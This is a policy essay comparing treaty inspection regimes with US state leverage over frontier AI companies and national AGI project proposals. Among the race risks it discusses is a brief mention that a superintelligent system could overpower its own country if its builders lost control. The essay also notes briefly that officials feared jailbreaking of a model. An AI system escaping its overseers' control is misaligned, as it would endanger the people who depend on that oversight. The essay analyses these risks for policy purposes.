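Once inside, the inspectors work under "managed access", which lets a site protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. Staff may put away papers, cover equipment and log off computers. They can limit a chemical analysis to checking whether a listed chemical is present, so that it doesn't reveal the recipe for a commercial product. They can also ask inspectors to choose some buildings at random instead of seeing them all.

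Suppose a site has 20 buildings and the inspectors may pick any five. If a violation is hidden in one building, they have a 25 per cent chance of choosing it, and if it takes up four, they have about a 72 per cent chance of choosing at least one. Managed access is therefore more likely to detect large operations than small ones.

A host that covers something during an inspection must make "every reasonable effort" to show by other means that it isn't part of a violation, perhaps by lifting part of the cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway. The host may also restrict access to protect national security, though not to hide a violation. A government that is hiding a violation will also cite national security, and inspectors may be unable to tell whether the reason is real. The 1998 US law implementing the treaty goes further, letting the president refuse an inspection that might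 threaten national security.

Nobody knows how well challenge inspections would work in a real dispute. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) called them "uncharted territory" because no government had ever requested one. An accuser might have to reveal its intelligence sources, and if the inspectors found nothing, a guilty government could claim to be innocent.

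### Why the chemical industry supported inspection

American chemical companies lobbied against the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of poison gas in war. By the 1990s they were lobbying for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would send foreign inspectors into their plants. In *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention* (Remillard 1997), the president of their trade association describes senators' surprise at hearing the industry argue for the treaty.

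The companies had several reasons to support the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). Agent Orange, the herbicide US forces sprayed in Vietnam, and other scandals had damaged the industry's reputation, and supporting disarmament could help repair it. The treaty also restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that stay out. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Business backs the CWC*, the head of the Chemical Manufacturers Association warned that American companies could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in foreign sales if the United States did not join. Industry representatives had also advised the negotiators, who wrote protection for commercial secrets into the treaty.

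Private profit worked in favour of disarmament here, because the companies earned almost nothing from chemical weapons and a great deal from exports. The campaigners of the 1930s had expected the opposite. Support for the chemical treaty extended beyond makers of bulk chemicals. The Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective* lists the main American drug and biotechnology associations among the treaty's supporters, although the drug industry later objected to routine visits under the biological treaty.

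### A weapons programme inside a civilian agency

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons but allows work on dangerous germs for medicine and defence. The negotiators left out inspections, which the Soviet Union would not have accepted on its territory at the time. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

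The Soviet Union created Biopreparat in the early 1970s, soon after signing the treaty. Officially it belonged to the civilian microbiological industry, and some of its institutes did produce vaccines and medicines. But it also secretly developed weapons from the bacteria and viruses that cause anthrax, plague and smallpox. The wider weapons programme had roots in the 1920s and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. According to CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland, a small directorate of the General Staff ran the military part of the programme, and a government commission oversaw all Soviet weapons development.

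The civilian work gave Biopreparat an excuse for owning large fermentation tanks and collections of dangerous germs. The state also decided where Biopreparat's scientists could travel and what they could publish. A private company can swear its staff to secrecy, but it can't normally censor the press or stop employees from leaving the country.

The first strong hint of the programme came in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and some Western scientists believed them. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, provided much better evidence in 1989, when he defected to Britain and described the network. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, went to the United States in 1992. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and ordered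 an end to it.

Western governments knew little about Biopreparat for about 15 years, then learned most of what they needed from people who had worked there.

### Why the visits to Russia ended

American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, after their governments privately pressured Moscow. The hosts delayed them, denied any weapons work and kept them away from some equipment, but the visitors still saw laboratories and test chambers that made little sense for vaccine research. At the virus institute in Siberia, a scientist told the British inspector David Kelly that the staff worked with smallpox, which the institute had no permission to keep.

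Soviet experts, including Alibek, made a return visit to American sites that December. Alibek had believed that the United States was also cheating, but he was ready to look at the evidence, and he later wrote that the abandoned facilities changed his mind. His superiors still wanted a report that accused the Americans, whatever the visit had shown.

In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to visit one another's civilian sites first and then settle the rules for military ones. A British minister told the UK Parliament that American and British officials visited four Russian facilities, in October 1993 and January 1994. Russian experts then visited sites in the United States and Britain, including plants owned by the drug company Pfizer.

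The process broke down over the military laboratories. The Russian armed forces did not want to open theirs, and Russia demanded equal access to Western military sites, including some outside the United States and Britain. The three governments also disagreed about how to protect secrets during visits. The visits had stopped by the mid-1990s, and Russia's main military biological laboratories have stayed closed to Western inspectors.

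This episode is better evidence about ownership than a comparison of the two treaties, because the technology and the inspecting governments stayed the same. Pfizer's private plants and Biopreparat's state-owned institutes both admitted visitors, while the Russian military laboratories did not. Whether a site was military mattered more than whether a state owned it. But the Biopreparat visits came after defectors had exposed the programme, when Moscow badly wanted good relations with the West, so they don't show that a state-owned civilian site would normally be open.

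### The American rejection of the 2001 protocol

Members of the biological weapons treaty had been negotiating since 1995 to add an inspection system, Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*. The 2001 draft would have made governments declare their biodefence programmes (work on vaccines, detectors and other protection against germ attacks), along with certain laboratories and production plants. Inspectors would have visited some of these sites at random and investigated suspected violations.

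On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft Biological Weapons Protocol. In the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he argues that it would not improve verification and would put "national security and confidential business information at risk". Kellerhals (2001), in *Proposed Biological Weapons Protocol Unfixable, U.S. Official Says*, also reports a concern that it would weaken international export controls.

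The concern about company secrets was plausible. A drug company may earn most of its money from one strain of microbe and the conditions in which it grows. If an inspector took a sample, a competitor might use it to learn the results of years of research. The American drug industry therefore opposed routine visits, though it had supported the chemical treaty. Managed access could have helped, but showing that a large fermentation plant has never grown anthrax is harder than testing a sample for one banned chemical without learning anything else.

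The US government also had secrets to protect. Biodefence researchers study how an attack might work, and their results can show an enemy which vaccines or detectors would fail. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly built a small germ plant from commercial equipment to see whether terrorists could, and that they planned to make a strain of anthrax that might defeat vaccines. Officials called this work defensive, but it looked much like preparation for an attack, and another government could not have confirmed its purpose without seeing it.

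Other American experts thought the draft was worth having. At the congressional hearing where Mahley testified (*The Biological Weapons Convention*, 2001), two weeks before the rejection, the former ambassador James Leonard admitted the draft's flaws but argued that it would make the United States safer. *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) called the decision "a huge mistake". Critics of the rejection also pointed out that the draft was weak partly because negotiators had already accepted American demands to limit visits.

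Mahley could have been right that the draft was both too intrusive and too weak, which the transparency–security trade-off allows. Leonard held the draft to a lower standard, arguing that even imperfect visits would make cheating riskier and more expensive. That standard seems better for a treaty that otherwise had no inspections, as long as the visits did not wrongly clear cheats.

### Separating ownership from the other differences

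Biological weapons work is harder to inspect than bulk chemical production. A useful chemical arsenal takes tonnes of material, while a small sample of bacteria can grow into a dangerous quantity within days. Staff can also sterilise the equipment before inspectors arrive. If the Soviet Union had used private contractors for its germ weapons, inspectors would have faced most of the same problems.

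But biological inspection can sometimes work, and private companies' records can help expose a state programme. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors found that Iraq had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use. Much of the evidence came from the foreign companies that had sold Iraq the material. In 1995 Iraq admitted to making germ weapons, and the next year the inspectors oversaw the destruction of Al Hakam, a state plant that Iraq had presented as an animal-feed factory. The inspectors had unusual powers over a defeated country under sanctions, and no great power would grant them the same powers.

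The design of the treaties matters as much. The biological treaty had no inspectors to send to Biopreparat, so its failure doesn't show that inspectors would have missed the weapons work. In the *Journal on Chemical and Biological Weapons*, Dando and Whitby (2025) argue that a stronger treaty would probably need declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemical weapons, but consider rapid progress unlikely.

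Cases under the chemical treaty itself offer a fairer test, because the rules stay the same. Syria joined in 2013, and inspectors verified the destruction of its declared stockpile, yet President Bashar al-Assad continued to use chemical weapons (Koblentz, *Chemical Security Is National Security*, 2026). The OPCW had reported gaps in Syria's declaration since 2014 but could not find everything missing from it. After Assad fell in December 2024, inspectors confirmed that his government had deliberately hidden parts of its programme. The new government added sites and weapons to the declaration in June 2026, according to the Syrian Network for Human Rights, but 19 of the 26 disputed issues were still open at the end of that month. In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 previously undeclared bombs (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era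 Chemical Weapons*, 2026).

Russia is a similar case. The OPCW verified the destruction of its declared stockpile in 2017, and six months later somebody used a Soviet-developed nerve agent against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Milton Leitenberg, a historian of the Soviet germ programme, says in *The Unravelling* (2026) that Russia does not care about either treaty.

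Commercial plants have no comparable record of cheating under the chemical treaty, but this may be more because most companies have no reason to make nerve gas than because inspections work. Private groups that want such weapons can hide them too. The Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo bought chemicals through front companies, built a sarin plant and attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995. The treaty was not yet in force, but Japanese police failed to stop the group in time.

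The evidence doesn't show that state ownership by itself makes a programme harder to verify. Inspectors successfully checked state stockpiles that governments declared, and they visit China's state-owned chemical plants under the same rules as private plants elsewhere. Verification failed where a government wanted to hide weapons and could keep outsiders away from the people and places involved. States have more power to do this than companies, and closed states have the most. Ownership is only part of that power, since a government can also impose secrecy on a private contractor.

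Dual use made the problem worse in both countries. Biopreparat also made medicines, which gave it cover for weapons work. American biodefence was genuine but looked suspicious from outside, and it gave Washington a reason to refuse visits. Frontier AI could raise both problems. If a government nationalised its AI developers and called the new agency civilian, a rival that remembered Biopreparat would have little reason to believe it. The rival would want to inspect the data centres, especially any that the armed forces used.

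## The US government's growing hold on AI companies, 2025–2026

The US government had not nationalised any frontier AI developer by December 2026. But that year it shut one company out of military work for refusing its terms, forced the same company to withdraw a new model from the public, and persuaded another to delay a release. Congress had passed no law giving officials this kind of control. They relied on procurement rules, export controls and the companies' wish to stay on good terms with Washington.

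Most of what the US government gained in 2026 was influence over who may use a finished model. A treaty with China limiting the development of frontier AI would require more. The government would have to be able to stop a training run, the long computation that produces a new model. It would also have to let foreign inspectors into private data centres, bind every developer in the country, and keep to the treaty after the next presidential election.

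### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, signed its contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It refused to let Claude be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reconstructs the dispute from a court opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary), told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March he declared that Claude posed a significant supply chain risk. The department then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

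The department had used two separate legal designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). In August a federal judge in California found that one was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to do so, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

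Hegseth was using his department's power as a customer. He could stop the department from using Claude, and stop contractors from using it in their Pentagon work, but Anthropic kept training models and selling them to everyone else. The ban may have had more effect as a warning to other AI companies than as a restriction on Anthropic. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems the day after the government moved against Anthropic, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI had taken note of Anthropic's treatment.

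In this dispute the government used its leverage to remove a company's limits on military AI. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* reports that Chinese analysts read the dispute as proof that Washington will not let a company's safety commitments override national security. Analysts who hold this view have less reason to be reassured by private ownership. They might also conclude that American companies usually do what their government wants, which would make an American promise to restrain those companies slightly easier to believe.

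### Voluntary access under the June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It provides for a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

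Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorize compulsory licensing. Some officials had wanted mandatory testing. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, secured the voluntary approach and the 30-day limit.

The order gives a negotiator very little to bargain with. It does not restrict training or mention foreign inspectors, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that it leaves gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. The next president could also revoke it with a signature, as Trump did with President Biden's 2023 order on AI on his first day back in office.

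Officials finished the detailed framework in August and were still keeping it secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders could not tell about it. One of these unknowns, on which an inspection agreement might depend, was whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

The order's most useful contribution may be its test for when a model becomes dangerous. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a compulsory system would need such a measure. A treaty would need one too, but China could hardly accept a limit that it was not allowed to see. The US government has a real reason to keep the threshold secret, since publishing it could reveal what American cyber forces can do. The transparency–security trade-off therefore arises even before anyone asks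 to inspect a data centre.

### The restriction on Claude Fable 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5, which was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, and Fable 5, the version for the general public. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains that the government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 because it feared that hostile states and criminals could "jailbreak" the model (trick it into ignoring its safeguards). Amazon's cloud business had reportedly warned officials about this risk. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify such a broad restriction.

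American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even if the foreigner is in the United States. A company that cannot check the nationality of millions of users has to block everyone, which is probably why Americans lost access too. The restriction was temporary. Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.2, on 9 November (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, November 2026).

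OpenAI was more cautious. On 26 June, two weeks after the Fable order, it released its new GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news. Officials had approved a wider release by 8 July. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded that the voluntary scheme amounted to compulsory licensing, and the more left-leaning Center for American Progress came to the same view.

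Just Security had argued that courts would quickly block any permit system that lacked a basis in law. Both views can be right, because a court can act only if a company sues, and OpenAI had little reason to sue over a delay of less than two weeks. Export controls also have a firmer legal basis than the June order, and the statute behind them exempts most decisions from the ordinary rules for challenging an agency. But if a treaty required a halt of a year or more, the companies would have far more to lose, and informal pressure might not be enough.

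Export controls also regulate the wrong activity for a treaty on development. They restrict who may receive a model, but a developer can usually keep training new ones. They could slow the work by excluding foreign researchers, though American staff could continue. A limit on public release can also leave a dangerous system in use. Before the Fable order, Anthropic had withheld an earlier Mythos model from the public but given it to selected companies. The controls would make foreign inspection harder too, because showing a controlled model to a Chinese inspector could itself be an export that needed a licence.

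### Soft nationalisation and military secrets

The Cairo Review calls these developments "soft nationalization" and expects them to proceed in stages. The government first learns what companies are building, then sets conditions on what they may release, and later draws them into classified work. Outright seizure becomes a serious option only if these measures fail or a crisis occurs. The events of 2026 only partly followed this order, because classified work was well under way before the government began to influence releases.

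The national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a Top Secret setting since 2024. The NSA was reportedly using Mythos by early June 2026 to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, with Anthropic engineers working inside the agency. On 5 June Trump directed the national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff.

Russia kept Western inspectors out of its biological laboratories to protect military secrets, and the United States could keep Chinese inspectors out of American AI companies to protect this intelligence work. Doing the intelligence work in separate buildings and on separate computer systems from the training of new models would make inspections easier to allow.

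### What a 5 per cent shareholding would add

On 5 June Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Senator Bernie Sanders had called for public ownership of half of each big AI company. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) described a proposed "Public Wealth Fund" to which OpenAI would donate shares, and said Anthropic was not taking part. In early July the Financial Times reported that Altman had suggested each leading developer contribute 5 per cent, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). The fund was still a proposal late that summer.

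With 5 per cent of the votes, the government would still need about 47 per cent of the other votes to win a shareholder vote, only slightly less than half. Shareholders also do not normally vote on training runs. Ordinary shares carry even less influence at OpenAI, where a non-profit foundation appoints the directors under the company's 2025 reorganisation.

The government's control over a company depends more on the terms of the deal than on the size of the stake. In August 2025 the government agreed to take about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, but it got no board seat and promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Two months earlier it had obtained a single "golden share" in US Steel, which pays it nothing but lets the president veto some plant closures and any move of production abroad. A golden share in an AI developer could include a veto over training, which five per cent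 of the ordinary shares would not provide.

A shareholding might even make restraint a little less attractive to the government. If a developer were worth $1 trillion and a pause halved its value, the government's 5 per cent stake would fall from $50 billion to $25 billion. That loss is small beside the American defence budget and probably would not decide the matter, but the government would bear it while also having to enforce the pause. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, raises the conflict between owning a company and regulating it. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that the companies may want insurance against regulation. If giving the government shares led to lighter rules, public ownership would reduce the state's control over the companies.

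### Licensing without ownership

A law could require every developer to hold a licence before training a model above a certain size. The government could then refuse or suspend the licence without owning any of the company.

Nuclear power offers a working example. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses privately owned reactors and can order them to shut down. Under an agreement in force since 1980, licence holders must admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency if the agency selects their plants. The United States excludes sites with direct national security significance. A similar exclusion for AI could leave out the data centres China most wanted to see.

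| Measure | Stop a training run | Admit foreign inspectors | Bind every developer | Last beyond one administration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon ban on a supplier | No | No | No, it covers one company | Only if the next administration keeps it |
| June 2026 executive order | No | No | No, it covers volunteers | Only if the next administration keeps it |
| Export controls on a model | Not directly | No, and inspectors might need an export licence | Possibly, but officials have acted case by case | The law would last, but each control could change |
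| 5% shareholding | No | No | No | Yes, with little power attached |
| Licensing law | Yes | Yes, if Congress includes it | Yes | Until Congress repeals it |

Congress would have to pass a law to require licences, and developers might challenge it under the First Amendment, since courts have treated some computer code as speech. Even with a licence requirement, the United States could still leave a treaty, as it did in 2019 when Trump withdrew from the 1987 agreement on intermediate-range missiles. But repealing the licensing law would take a vote in both houses of Congress, usually with months of public warning, and a rival could use that time to respond.

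### Why competing companies cannot easily agree to slow down

American competition law would make it risky for the leading AI developers to agree to slow down, even if they all wanted to. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay better products looks like an agreement to restrict output. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Customers who successfully sue over an illegal agreement can collect three times their losses.

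On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). The claim seems weak if public statements are the only evidence, because competitors may hold the same opinion without having agreed on anything. But the threat of a lawsuit can discourage companies from holding the detailed talks that a real slowdown would require.

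Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators.

A government order changes the position under antitrust law because a company that obeys it has not made an agreement with its competitors. But the government must actually require the conduct. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse a scheme to raise prices by showing that officials had known about it and tacitly approved. AI developers could face the same problem if the White House merely encouraged them to pause and they settled the terms among themselves.

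Congress could also authorise a supervised agreement. The Defense Production Act of 1950 gave companies an antitrust defence for some government-sponsored agreements, and officials used it to coordinate medical supplies during the covid pandemic. State ownership of all the developers would also remove the antitrust problem, since agreements between companies with the same owner don't count as conspiracy, but a licensing law would do so without the government having to buy them.

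### Divided authority in Washington and Beijing

Even if the US government had legal power over the companies, China would not necessarily know which American officials could make a promise. Asia Society finds that the agencies that best understand frontier models often lack authority over them, while those with authority often understand them less well. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the most experience testing models, but its arrangements with developers are voluntary and it cannot block a release. The White House removed the center's new head after four days in April 2026 because he had worked for Anthropic. The NSA has more influence, but a spy agency is an awkward partner for talks with Beijing. The Treasury, the State Department and the White House cyber office also have claims to a role.

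Most of China's leading developers are private too, but they operate under what The Cairo Review calls "state steering". The government influences them through registration rules, purchasing, access to compute and partnerships with state-owned firms. It can already make a private developer serve national goals, so it has little need to buy one. A full takeover might also drive away the researchers who make the company valuable.

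The Cyberspace Administration of China requires security assessments before companies offer generative AI to the public. China's 2023 rules exempt research that companies do not offer to the public, so China's formal system also covers release more clearly than training. Beijing could probably stop a training run anyway by instructing the company or cutting off its compute, but it would be harder for outsiders to confirm that it had.

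The Chinese diplomats negotiating a deal may not control the bodies that would have to carry it out. The foreign ministry can't direct the economic planners, the security services or the army, and no Chinese agency has both expertise in testing frontier models and authority over all three. Asia Society says Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff, could matter more than the formal negotiators because he sits on the Communist Party commissions for national security and cyberspace. US negotiators would want evidence that someone at that level had approved an agreement.

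### The disagreement over state control

State control appeals to a negotiator because one government could hold every company to the same limit. It could also replace the government's improvised pressure on AI companies in 2026 with written rules that a foreign government could read.

R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes outright ownership and also equity stakes, which it calls "soft" nationalisation. It uses that term more narrowly than The Cairo Review does. It argues that competition shows which ideas work, and that political direction would weaken innovation. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) similarly warns that restrictions on American models could help Chinese companies sell theirs. Washington would then have a smaller lead to offer in exchange for Chinese concessions. But a smaller lead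 might also give Beijing less reason to fear a sudden shift in power, so it is unclear whether slower American progress would make a deal harder.

Favouritism is a greater danger to a treaty. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration able to block a model can demand concessions from its developer. A president could also restrict one company and spare another in which the president's family had invested. China would have good reason to distrust American compliance if exemptions depended on personal connections. Published limits and court review would reduce this risk. The R Street Institute prefers generally applicable regulation to government ownership, and a law setting the same training limit for every developer could be one such regulation.

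## Proposals for a single US government AI project

Some writers want the US government to merge the leading American AI developers into one project under its direction, whereas a licensing law would leave them competing with one another. A merger would give China a single American programme to bargain over, although most supporters of the idea have wanted to beat China rather than bargain with it.

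### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a national project in June 2024. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) notes that he had by then founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at nearly all mental work. *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, predicts that the US government will be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

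He called this a forecast more than a recommendation, but he also thought a private effort would be worse. In his view, start-ups could not stop Chinese spies from stealing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. He also did not think a chief executive should command what would amount to a weapon of mass destruction. Finally, he thought competing companies might neglect safety to stay ahead, whereas a single project could use part of its lead to work on safety.

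Aschenbrenner imagined AI developers having something like Boeing's relationship with the Pentagon. They would merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred key researchers would move to a secure site. He did not expect the military to seize the companies, but the government would control their work even if private shareholders still owned them.

Under his plan, democratic allies would join the project, much as Britain and the United States pooled their atomic research in 1943. A wider group of countries, including non-democracies, would share the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects. In return, the United States would promise not to attack them with superintelligence.

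China would have little reason to trust that promise, because nothing could enforce it once the United States had the stronger system. Gromyko raised a similar objection to the American atomic plan in 1947. *The IAEA Solution*, a formal model of technology races, finds that a trailing state will sometimes give up one technology if the leader shares other discoveries. But when the rewards for being first are high, such a bargain prevents a race only if the gap between the two states falls within certain limits.

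Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed. The government built closer ties with several developers in 2026, but they were still separate companies in December. So far he has been wrong about who would pay, since he expected Congress to provide trillions of dollars. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* compares the Manhattan Project with Stargate, a privately funded data-centre venture. Investors had committed roughly $100 billion a year to Stargate, about the same share of the economy as the Manhattan Project at its peak. Companies that can raise this much have less reason to accept a government merger.

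### The Commission's recommendation

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission is an advisory body that Congress created in 2000 to study how trade with China affects national security. The first item in its November 2024 *Recommendations* was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

The specific measures were more modest than the name suggested and would not require the government to own or merge any company. The Commission wanted long-term government contracts and funding for AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI equipment its highest priority rating, which makes suppliers fill those orders before others.

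The state-run newspaper China Daily (2024) described the proposal as an effort to compete with China and cited experts who thought the Commission's report made Washington look weak. This coverage is little evidence of what Chinese leaders privately thought, because a state newspaper would be unlikely to admit that they were alarmed.

The Commission can only advise Congress. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the launch of the Genesis Mission, comparing its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. But the mission works with private companies to speed up scientific research, using AI and the national laboratories' computers. It did not merge AI developers or try to be the first to build AGI.

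A merged project would also be hard to protect. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), written after a year of research into how to secure such a project, judged that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. A national project that hired researchers from those labs could also hire some of the spies.

### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the assumptions behind the race for the sake of argument, then tries to show that they make racing a bad idea.

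Proposals for a single US government AI project start from the belief that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. Military power would have to jump quickly, because rivals could match or interrupt a gradual improvement. Superintelligence would also have to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent, or the losing state could still threaten to destroy American cities.

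They then assume that governments understand all this and care most about their own survival. These beliefs give the United States a reason to race, because China might otherwise get there first.

But a Chinese government with the same beliefs would see an American project as a threat to its survival. It might risk a limited attack on data centres or chip factories, hoping that the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons. Security good enough to stop Chinese spies from stealing the research would give China more reason to attack, because it could no longer keep up through theft. Putting the whole project at one secure site would also make it easier to destroy.

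Winning the race would also bring dangers. An AI system that could defeat every other country's armed forces could probably defeat its own country's too, if its builders lost control of it. This military advantage also depends on AI improving very fast, which would leave little time to work out how to control each new version. Even if the builders kept control, a few officials or executives with such a system might be able to overthrow American democracy.

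Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma. Each would prefer to hold back if the other did, but would race if it expected the other to race. They illustrate this with payoffs like these:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10 each | US 0, China 2 |
| **US races** | US 2, China 0 | 1 each |

Suppose the United States thinks China will hold back with probability q. For the United States, holding back is then worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so holding back is better whenever q is above one in nine, or about 11 per cent. Because this threshold is so low, even quite unreliable verification could be enough to make holding back the better choice.

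How sure each side must be that the other will not race depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If that payoff were 9 instead of 2, each side would need to be more than 50 per cent sure. Above 10, each would race whatever the other did. Katzke and Futerman keep the payoff low by assuming that racing is very dangerous and that governments want security rather than dominance. A government that wanted to dominate its rivals, or thought the dangers were small, could reasonably assign racing alone a higher payoff.

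They also show why danger alone might not stop a race. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, but a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If it considers both outcomes equally disastrous, it will build superintelligence. An agreement that reduced the second risk below 10 per cent would reverse that decision. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also argue that self-interest could lead states to stop.

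### What each side has to believe

The trap works only if each government believes the other could win outright. If AI strengthens armies gradually, a country can fall somewhat behind and still defend itself, so it has less reason to race or attack. Katzke and Futerman accept this, and distinguish the pursuit of a general technological lead from a race to superintelligence. Patell and Guest doubt that a decisive advantage is possible. But a government that set up a crash programme to win one would give its rival strong evidence that it thought such an advantage was possible.

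Katzke and Futerman consider three ways a US project might avoid provoking a war. The first is that China might not realise how important superintelligence is. They reply that the United States would then have no reason to race. That doesn't follow, because American leaders might want to win before China realised what was at stake. Chinese leaders could then discover the danger late, when they had little time to do anything except attack.

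The second possibility is that the US tries to keep the project secret. Katzke and Futerman think this would fail because large data centres are easy to see. They are probably right that the buildings and their electricity use would be hard to hide, but a satellite photograph cannot show how capable a model is. China might therefore overestimate American progress and attack a project that was years from success.

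China might also hold back from attacking if it had a good chance of winning the race. Suppose Chinese leaders value victory, or a restored balance of power, at 10 and defeat or disaster at 0. If a limited attack has a 40 per cent chance of restoring the balance and otherwise ends in disaster, it is worth 4. They would attack once their chance of winning the race fell below 40 per cent. A close race would therefore reduce the risk of attack, but neither side could slow down for safety without risking falling behind. If merging the American developers gave the United States a much larger lead, China's chance of winning could fall below 40 per cent, making an attack look worthwhile.

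### What merging the developers would change

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two AI races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. A national project would mostly end the competition among American companies, but its effect on the race between the superpowers is harder to predict.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a tentative research note, suggests that the benefit at home would probably not be very large. Teams inside one project could still compete, and regulation could slow companies down without merging them. Competition can also make companies more careful, because they examine one another's systems and may publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

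If the United States pooled all its computing power, it might move further ahead of China and then be able to pause when AI became dangerous. But China might respond by merging its own developers, perhaps more quickly than the United States had. The American project might also lose time to bureaucracy and miss ideas that competing companies would have tried. Politicians would find it hard to pause, even with a comfortable lead, after telling voters that the project existed to beat China.

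China could also try to slow the project down. Forethought gives the example of a blockade of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that an AI race will make a crisis over the island more likely to turn into war. Forethought guesses, with little confidence, that merging Western projects would intensify the race with China.

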